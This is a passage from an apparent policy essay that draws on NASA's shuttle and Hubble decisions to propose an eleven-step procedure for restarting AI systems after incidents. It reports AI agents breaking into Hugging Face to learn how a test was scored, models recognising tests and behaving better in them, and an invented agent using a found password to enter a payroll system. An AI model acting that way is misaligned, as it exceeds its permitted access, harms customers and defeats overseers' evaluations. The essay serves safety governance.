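or 7 percent. Either NASA was lucky to get as far as it did or the new figures are somewhat too high. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give a slightly lower figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight. Any of these numbers is far closer to the shuttle's record than the managers' estimate.

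A thorough analysis before the Challenger and Columbia accidents would have found only part of the shuttle's risk. Benjamin and colleagues roughly estimated that part by removing from the hindsight model what engineers had learned from the two accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times this estimate. They made similar comparisons for uncrewed rockets, using records of launch failures.

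| Vehicle | How engineers developed it | Full early risk compared with known risk |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz | Under extreme time pressure | About 10 times |
| Space shuttle, before its 25th flight | As a new, reusable design | About 5 times |
| Atlas | Under moderately strong time pressure | About 3 times |
| Delta | From an earlier rocket, replacing its unreliable parts | About the same |

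Four cases are too few to establish a law, but it makes sense that hidden risks are largest when people build something new in a hurry. Benjamin and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for these risks. If the full risk is k times the calculated risk, an operation with a risk limit of L is acceptable only when the calculated risk is below L/k. With a limit of 1 in 200 and a k of 5, the calculated risk would have to be below 1 in 1,000. AI is new and companies are building it in a hurry, so k could be large, but nobody has the records to estimate it.

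More experience does not reliably reduce hidden risks. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the shuttle's risk barely improved over its first 25 flights. It fell in steps, mostly after disasters had shown engineers what to fix, and was almost ten times lower by the end of the programme. Even after Columbia, NASA did not expect the foam that came off during a 2005 flight to be among that flight's main risks. "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss," Wayne Hale said afterwards, according to SpaceNews.

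NASA could learn from a detailed record. Johnson's catalogue of the shuttle's accidents and close calls includes a loose screw that jammed an airlock hatch shut and a brief fire between the tyres on landing. The nearest equivalents for AI are much rougher. Common Dreams (2026) described a study that collected nearly 700 cases of apparent scheming by AI agents between October 2025 and March 2026, from complaints that users posted on the social network X. The rate of reported cases rose almost fivefold in that time. The posts may be a useful early warning, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many people were using agents and how many of those who had problems complained.

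An AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas filming a shuttle's fuel tank does not affect whether foam comes off it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July mostly to find out how a test was scored, so a model's behaviour can depend on the test. Barkett and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot yet verify that whatever makes a model behave safely in tests will also make it behave safely in use.

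A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether a model can recognise tests. If a model misbehaves in 3 percent of tasks and cannot recognise tests, it has only about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 of them without a failure. Suppose instead that it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. It will then fail only 0.3 percent of tests, and its chance of a clean result rises to 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74 percent. Running more tests of the same kind is inefficient, because the testers learn nothing from the 90 percent that the model recognises.

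The statement of residual risk is the step that transfers least well to AI. NASA could compare the Hubble flight's debris estimate with a fixed limit, and the comparison was meaningful because engineers had radar data on the debris and had studied its effects on a shuttle. An AI company can report what it tested and how its model did, but for now a single figure for the chance of catastrophe would be little better than NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

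### One launch, or millions of uses a day

Griffin could approve preparations for the Hubble flight in 2006 and leave the final decision until just before launch. The flight then lasted 13 days. An AI model may answer millions of people every day for months while its developer changes it, so a single go/no-go decision covers far more than it did for the shuttle flight.

Continuous use makes very small risks matter. Suppose each use of a system has an independent 1 in 100 million chance of causing a serious accident. A shuttle with that risk per flight would have been extremely safe, but an AI system used 100 million times a day would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one such accident each day.

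This contrast is not exact, because NASA flew the shuttle many times and changed its design along the way. Launches continued while the engineers' "action" on the foam stayed open. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the tank, more debris hit the shuttle, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80 percent. The slides for STS-113 wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed in 60 flights.

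Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer match for AI. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. It sought approval for the plane as a variant of the existing 737, which was quicker than certifying a new aircraft and saved airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots. During development, engineers gave MCAS more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and somebody judged each change acceptable. In October 2018, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS, which forced one plane's nose down until it crashed. Airlines kept flying the model, and a second plane crashed in March 2019.

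An AI company can make the same mistake by treating a more capable model as an update to one it has already approved. It can also repeat NASA's mistake of keeping a system in use while engineers are still looking for the cause of a fault. NASA's readiness review offers only limited protection against either mistake because it happens at a set time before a particular launch. For AI, somebody would also have to decide which changes and warnings require a new review.

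Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find a related fault in the *safety cases* that AI researchers have proposed. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In aerospace and nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case during design and keep revising it until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe to fly, Feakins and colleagues write, because of decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI researchers have concentrated on release, so their argument is often just that tests found nothing wrong.

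One advantage of continuous use is that an AI company can release a model to a few users first and see what happens, whereas NASA had to send a full crew to Hubble. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a company move to each larger stage only when it has positive evidence of safety. A company that expands automatically unless somebody proves harm makes worried engineers prove the danger, as NASA did during Columbia's last flight.

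### Rollback and released weights

Nobody can recall a shuttle once its boosters are burning, so NASA could only keep a second shuttle ready to rescue the Hubble crew. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or go back to an earlier version (*rollback*). In some ways, this is a much better fallback than a rescue in orbit. Anthropic, for example, withdrew two models in June 2026 and restored them 19 days later.

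The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of rollback. Stopping OpenAI's agents prevented further damage, but it could not undo the break-in or take back anything they had learned from it. An earlier version also may not be safer. In OpenAI's decoy tests, the newer Astra did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so on that measure going back would have increased the danger. A company also needs to keep the version it removes so that investigators can question it, which METR could not do in this case.

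A developer cannot roll back a model whose *weights*, the numbers that training produces, are available for anybody to download. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a better one, but people who have the old file can keep using it and can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot pause such a model, so it will never have to decide whether to restart one.

A company that hosts a model therefore has a stronger fallback than NASA had, provided it notices the problem before the harm is done, but it has no fallback once it releases the weights. O'Connor and Scolese accepted the foam risk in 2006 because a damaged shuttle's crew could wait at the space station. That argument doesn't apply to publishing a dangerous model's weights, so the developer would need whatever evidence a restart would require before the first release.

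### Failing batteries and advancing rivals

Waiting put Hubble at risk because its batteries were wearing out. But grounding the shuttle hurt nobody, and no rival agency was preparing a less careful mission. An AI company's competitors can continue while it pauses, so, as Anthropic argues, the least careful of them may determine how fast the field moves.

The effect of a pause depends on the size of the developer's lead. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one on 3 December 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead. A six-month pause could use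 up all of it, if the followers kept up their pace without a leader to copy. The leading companies are probably closer to each other than to the open-weight developers, so one of them may lose its place after even a short pause.

These figures support short pauses better than long ones, but they don't show that a company should restart before it is ready. They compare publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. A delay can also keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for as long as the gap lasts, and even three to seven months is enough time to repair a lot of vulnerable software. If the danger is that a company's own agents will escape its control, stopping them removes that danger whatever its rivals do.

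NASA's experience is also a reason to examine any claim that time is running out. Hubble's batteries set a physical deadline, though engineers were able to postpone it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the delivery date for Node 2 an "artificial requirement", yet it put intense pressure on managers who could have moved it. Deadlines created by competition between AI companies fall between these two cases, because a company can't change its rivals' schedules but does choose its own launch dates. An executive may be tempted to treat an embarrassing delay as a dangerous one.

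Competition mainly weakens the rule O'Keefe relied on, that an operation should stay stopped until somebody proves it safe. NASA risked losing a telescope, but not lives, by following that rule. An AI company that follows it alone may leave the public exposed to worse systems from its competitors, so the rule works best when it applies to all the leading companies at once.

### One agency, several companies

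A single NASA administrator could ground every shuttle and had to answer to Congress for the decision, as O'Keefe did when he cancelled the Hubble mission. Several private companies build advanced AI, and each answers mainly to its own board and investors.

Public control did not make NASA safe. In *A Look Ahead*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA answered only to the White House and Congress, so only they could make it carry out the board's recommendations. They had also helped to cause the problem. In *History As Cause* (2003), the board wrote that constraints on NASA, not all of its own making, had contributed to both shuttle accidents, and it called on the White House and Congress to take responsibility for safety in future.

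Private launch companies were under stricter control than NASA on danger to people on the ground, which is even harder to reconcile with trusting public agencies more than companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited the risk that commercial launches and re-entries could pose to any individual to one in a million. Its rules did not apply to launches that the government directed, and NASA did not actively follow such standards when it brought shuttles home.

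But an outside regulator is not enough either. The FAA, which was responsible for approving the 737 MAX, delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing's employees. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers who raised concerns.

NASA's procedure ends with an administrator who can accept or refuse a risk for the whole programme, and AI has nobody in that position. This is a larger obstacle to using the procedure than private ownership. A chief executive can accept the risk from one company's models but not the combined risk from every company's models. A government could take on that role, but it would need people able to judge the evidence. Barkett and colleagues argue that people gain this expertise by building the systems, so it accumulates inside the companies and outsiders fall further behind every year. Even a regulator with full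 power to stop a restart would then depend on the company for the facts, as California's DMV depended on Cruise for the video of its crash.

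## A written procedure for restarting an AI system after an incident

A written restart procedure would let regulators rely less on a company's word, because before restarting the system the company would have to present evidence that someone else can check. Companies and lawmakers have already written parts of such a procedure, though mostly for approving new models rather than restarting failed ones.

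### What goes into a safety case

This evidence usually takes the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objectives* define what counts as safe enough, the *arguments* explain why the system meets them, the *evidence* supports the arguments, and the *scope* gives the conditions under which the case holds. The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether to proceed.

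Readers of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. O'Keefe applied the same burden of proof in 2004, but a safety case also has to define "safe". In one illustration, a system is unacceptable if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer must also write a new case once the model has improved by more than a set margin.

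A safety case must explain how its test results support the claim that a system is safe. If a company reports that its agent passed 500 tests, it must also explain why those tests resemble the work that customers will give the agent. Feakins and colleagues found this explanation missing from one published template for AI safety cases, which used test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

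### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, during its second halt, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict than an aircraft's.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese news summary of the guidelines, describes three defences that the documents must cover. First, the company must check its training data and scoring so that models do not learn to cheat, and watch for models that recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Second, it must keep attacking its own barriers to find weaknesses, and store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. Third, it must monitor agents as they work, and training must stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious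 alarm by a set deadline.

Before a run goes ahead, a colleague of the people who wrote the safety case writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the case, and a plan for pausing every affected run at once if someone finds a weakness that could invalidate it.

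After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find what in the training caused the behaviour, and the company should publish its findings and improvements. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing or grading training data for other models. Without this tracing, a halt could miss part of the problem.

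Under OpenAI's guidelines, one senior reviewer's refusal is enough to stop a run. This is stricter than NASA's rules, which let the administrator overrule a refusal. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has a veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it resumed training three days later, so it is unclear how far they governed that restart.

### Who recommends and who decides

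OpenAI had already described in May 2026 how it accepts residual risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) announced this framework as a supplement to the Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for the company's decisions.

In the new framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level. When it accepts a risk, it writes down why, and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reason might no longer hold. Such a record would be very useful in a restart procedure, because a company that has said in advance what would change its mind will find it harder to explain away a warning. But OpenAI gives no figure for how likely a severe harm may be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

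The framework also commits OpenAI to respond to incidents by looking for the root cause, containing the damage, fixing the problem and reporting it where the law requires. It has no step at which somebody decides whether the system may be restarted. Writing a retrospective and consulting outside experts are both optional. If a serious incident undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risk, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report on the model, but it does not promise to withdraw the model in the meantime.

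The leading companies divide responsibility for these decisions in similar ways. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, required its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to make the decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had an "appropriate corporate governance function" decide whether a safety case was adequate.

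In these 2025 documents, all three companies allowed for outside experts to advise or for governments to receive information in some circumstances. None gave an outsider the right to block a deployment or a standing right to read the whole file.

### Duties to report and powers to forbid

Most AI laws so far impose a duty to report incidents to an authority but do not let the authority keep the system switched off.

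| Law | Duty to report | Power over a restart |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines, but no approval step |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Fines, but no approval step |
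| US framework of June 2026 | None; companies may share models before release | None, though the government has used export controls |

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a restart rule. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the risk meets those criteria. Otherwise it must take steps such as withdrawing the model or adding safeguards, and then assess the risk again. This covers most of what a restart decision needs, but the company decides whether it has met its own criteria.

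The AI Act gives the Commission more power than the code does. The Commission can demand changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market, and fine a company that refuses. It can also begin with a "structured dialogue" and make the company's promises legally binding, which in principle could include its conditions for restarting. However, the power to withdraw or recall applies to models on the European market, so it fits the return of a public product much better than the restart of a training run inside a company.

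The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure and are aimed at catastrophes. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so a company may not have to report an agent that breaks into one customer's payroll system. Yet such a break-in may be the best warning the company gets, as the foam strike on Atlantis was for NASA in October 2002.

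### Proposals for withdrawing models and pausing together

Researchers have studied how to stop a system more than how to restart one. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, lists several measures short of switching a model off. A developer can restrict who uses it, how often and for what purposes, or limit its abilities. The paper recommends that developers keep control over access to their models and agree with business customers beforehand that these measures may be necessary. That seems sensible, because customers who have planned for an interruption will put less pressure on the developer to end it early.

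Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a joint scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). If one company's model fails tests for dangerous abilities, that company pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They all resume once they have adequate safety measures. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a formal agreement, a single auditor who tests every company's models, or a law.

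According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI called on 29 November 2026 for agreed levels of ability that no developer should exceed without showing that its safeguards are adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not set the level or explain how a company would pass, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that it also did not say who would verify the result. Companies would have to answer the same questions before a joint restart.

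### Eleven steps

The procedure below combines these parts with lessons from NASA's handling of Hubble. Some steps copy what NASA did well, and others address what it did badly.

| Step | What the company does | What it takes from the shuttle and Hubble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Lists what stops, what continues and where else it has used the faulty system | Copies: the flight stopped, but work on the telescope's new parts went on |
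| 2. Cause | Finds out why the system failed and why nobody prevented it | Copies: the Columbia board looked for a physical and an organisational cause |
| 3. Conditions | Sets measurable conditions for restarting before it tests any repair | Answers a failing: NASA and Gehman disagreed about what the board required |
| 4. Continuing work | Gives somebody the job and the money to produce the missing evidence | Answers a failing: after January 2004, nobody really had that job for a shuttle flight to Hubble |
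| 5. Outside review | Has independent people check whether it has met the conditions | Copies: the Return to Flight Task Group did this |
| 6. Residual risk | States the total risk that remains and the assumptions behind it | Answers a failing: O'Keefe cancelled the flight without a risk assessment |
| 7. Dissent | Records objections and answers them before the restart | Copies: O'Connor and Scolese voted no in writing in June 2006 |
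| 8. Signature | Has one named person accept the risk | Answers a failing: O'Keefe's decision "probably converged" over some weeks |
| 9. Staged restart | Brings the system back a little at a time | Copies: NASA flew to the station before it flew to Hubble |
| 10. Triggers | Decides in advance what will cause a new halt | Answers a failing: NASA kept flying after the foam strike of October 2002 |
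| 11. Summary | Publishes its reasons while people can still object | Answers a failing: NASA's white paper came after the decision |

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters most, because a company that tests its repair before setting a standard will be tempted to choose a standard that the repair already meets.

### An example: the agent that found a password

Fernhill is an invented company whose AI agent does office work for 2,000 businesses and completes 50,000 tasks a day. One Monday, the agent is matching invoices for a chain of dentists when it finds an administrator's password in a shared folder. It uses the password to open the chain's payroll system without permission, and the chain notices that evening.

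Fernhill switches off the agent for every customer that night, since any customer may have left passwords exposed. It leaves its question-answering assistant running because the assistant cannot log in to anything. Engineers find that the agent's model has also graded 40,000 examples for training its successor, and they set those examples aside.

To find the cause, they search the records of the last 90 days, which cover 4.5 million tasks. In 9,000 of these, the agent came across a password that nobody had given it, and in nine it used the password. That is 1 in 1,000 encounters, or one break-in every ten days, and nobody had noticed the first eight. Experiments show that training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, regardless of how it did so. Fernhill had also allowed the agent to try any login. Retraining would address only the first cause.

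On Wednesday, before anybody has tested a repair, Fernhill's chief executive approves three conditions for restarting:

- A new barrier outside the model must stop all of 200 deliberate attempts to log in without the customer's permission.
- The retrained agent must not use a stray password in any of 6,000 realistic tests.
- The estimated number of unauthorised logins must be below one a year across all customers.

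The third condition limits total risk, since there would be no such logins with the agent switched off. Fernhill cannot calculate whether one a year is the right limit, so it has to choose the limit and be ready to defend it to customers.

Twelve engineers then keep using the retrained agent in copies of office networks filled with fake records, so that evidence accumulates during the halt. They run 400 tests a day for 15 days. They also replay the nine real cases, as OpenAI did after one of its models misbehaved in internal use. In OpenAI's replays, new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the ones that got through to be minor.

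Fernhill's agent uses no stray passwords, and the barrier stops every attempt. By the same 3/n rule as for OpenAI's decoy tests, the agent might still try a stray password in 1 of 2,000 encounters, and the barrier might miss 1.5 percent of attempts. The agent has about 36,500 encounters a year, so a cautious estimate is

36,500 × 1/2,000 × 0.015 ≈ 0.3 unauthorised logins a year.

That is well below the limit, but two outside reviewers, from a security company and a nonprofit that tests AI, still have to check it. Fernhill gives them the records, the test designs and the version of the agent that caused the incident. The reviewers may publish their findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

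They find two problems. In 40 percent of the tests, the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised a test, so they count only the other 3,600. The possible rate of attempts rises to 1 in 1,200. The barrier also fails to cover an old login method that 4 percent of customers still use. If those customers have their share of the encounters, the estimate becomes

36,500 × 1/1,200 × (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.015) ≈ 1.7 a year,

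which breaks the third condition. Fernhill decides to leave those customers switched off, and the estimate falls to about 0.4.

Its statement of residual risk gives this figure and its assumptions, such as that real logins are no harder to block than the ones in the tests. It also allows for risks nobody has thought of. If these make the full risk five times the calculated risk, as with the shuttle before the Challenger accident, Fernhill should expect 2.2 unauthorised logins a year.

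The head of security objects to the restart on these grounds and wants to wait six weeks for a second barrier on the customers' own networks. The head of product replies in writing that even the pessimistic figure comes to about one break-in every nine years if only 100 customers get the agent back at first. The head of security appeals to a committee of the board. Unlike a NASA programme manager, Fernhill may not go ahead "at risk" during the appeal. The committee allows the small restart but forbids a full one until the second barrier is ready.

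The chief executive signs the acceptance, with the limit, the estimate and both sides of the argument attached. The head of product doesn't sign, because their bonus depends on sales. Each customer then chooses whether to switch the agent back on. This consent is weaker than an astronaut's, because the dentists' staff, whose pay records the agent opened, have no say.

About a month after the halt, the first 100 customers get the agent back for two weeks, during which it encounters stray passwords about 70 times. Starting with so few customers limits the harm if the repair has failed, and with only about five encounters a day, Fernhill's staff can read the record of every one. This stage cannot show that the repair works, because even the old agent would have had a 93 percent chance (0.999⁷⁰) of getting through it without a break-in. The agent then returns to 500 customers, and after that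 to everyone whom the barriers cover.

Fernhill has also agreed to stop the agent again after one unauthorised login, a serious alarm that nobody answers within 30 minutes, or seven blocked attempts in 30 days. At a rate of 1 in 1,200, the agent in full service would average 2.4 blocked attempts in 30 days and reach seven in only about 1 percent of such periods, so this limit would rarely cause a false alarm. If Fernhill upgrades the model or gives the agent new permissions, it has to go back to the third step.

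Fernhill told the nine affected customers about the break-ins as soon as it discovered what had happened. Before the second stage begins, it publishes its summary, which includes the first estimate, the reviewers' corrections and the security head's objection. That way, an outsider who spots a mistake can still affect what happens to the other 1,900 customers.

### Objections

Such a procedure can easily become paperwork. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps what a company has already decided. They also discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, that developers would do better to collect evidence than to write safety cases. Buhl and colleagues report similar criticism from other industries. Safety cases are hard to write well and hard to review, so a poor one may create false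 confidence. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

A company can help keep its restart procedure from becoming a formality by setting the conditions for restarting before the results are in and asking someone to argue against restarting. At Fernhill, these steps kept 80 customers switched off and delayed the full restart. Outsiders could also count how often a company's procedure has blocked or changed a restart. If it has never done so over many incidents, it is probably a formality.

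Reviewers' dependence on the company is harder to fix. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and one of the others had helped to lead its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied working with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed, and said that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to restrict auditors, and asked it to keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

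The letter gives only their side, so it can't settle whether the dismissals were fair. But it shows why a company should write down, before an incident, what outside reviewers may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. Reviewers would also be more independent if several companies paid into a common fund and someone outside those companies chose who reviewed each incident. They would still need the company's records, which is one reason to store them in a form that nobody can alter.

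Internal reviewers depend on the company even more, because it can reorganise them whenever it likes. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

Companies may also complain that the procedure is too slow. Fernhill's agent was off for about a month, but half of that time went on tests it needed anyway. The review, the dissent and the signature took perhaps ten days. A company can shorten these steps by choosing reviewers in advance and letting them watch the tests as they happen. For a minor fault, one reviewer and a two-page file might be enough. If halting the system is itself dangerous, for example because hospitals rely on it, the statement of residual risk should include the harm from leaving it off. That harm may justify an early restart with fewer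 functions.

Lawyers are likely to worry about written dissent, because someone who sues the company after an accident may obtain a memo that predicted it. This could make staff soften their warnings or withhold them. But warnings tend to exist in writing with or without a procedure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed such warnings months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests. Executives told them that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. A procedure would have required a considered reply, which might have prevented the incident or at least given the company a better defence.

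OpenAI promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation, and California's SB 53 gives some safety staff legal protection. Lawmakers could go further and limit the use of dissent reports in court. US law already bars National Transportation Safety Board accident reports from lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on preventing the next crash. The limit should not cover the underlying facts, or companies could hide evidence by putting it in a dissent report.

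Critics who think that only a regulator's veto would bind a company are largely right, because a company can rewrite its own procedure and its chief executive can replace an official who says no. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements, so even a company that would be subject to them accepts that voluntary rules are not enough. When an incident puts outsiders in serious danger, somebody outside the company should have to approve the restart.

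However, a veto does not replace the procedure. A regulator with no file to read must either trust the company or refuse every request to restart. If the regulator publishes no conditions, it can also be as hard to hold to account as the Commerce Department was in June. Companies can start using the procedure before legislators agree on a veto.

An agreement between rival companies to stop developing a product could look like a breach of competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a report that Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. The legal risk is an obstacle to such a plan, but it hardly affects the procedure described here, because Fernhill can halt and restart its own agent without asking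 a competitor.

Companies can also tell each other what went wrong and how they fixed it, which carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to stop and start. If they do need to pause together, a public authority could set the conditions, or one auditor could apply the same test to each company separately, much as Alaga and Schuett suggest. Each company would then restart when it passed, without agreeing on a date with the others.
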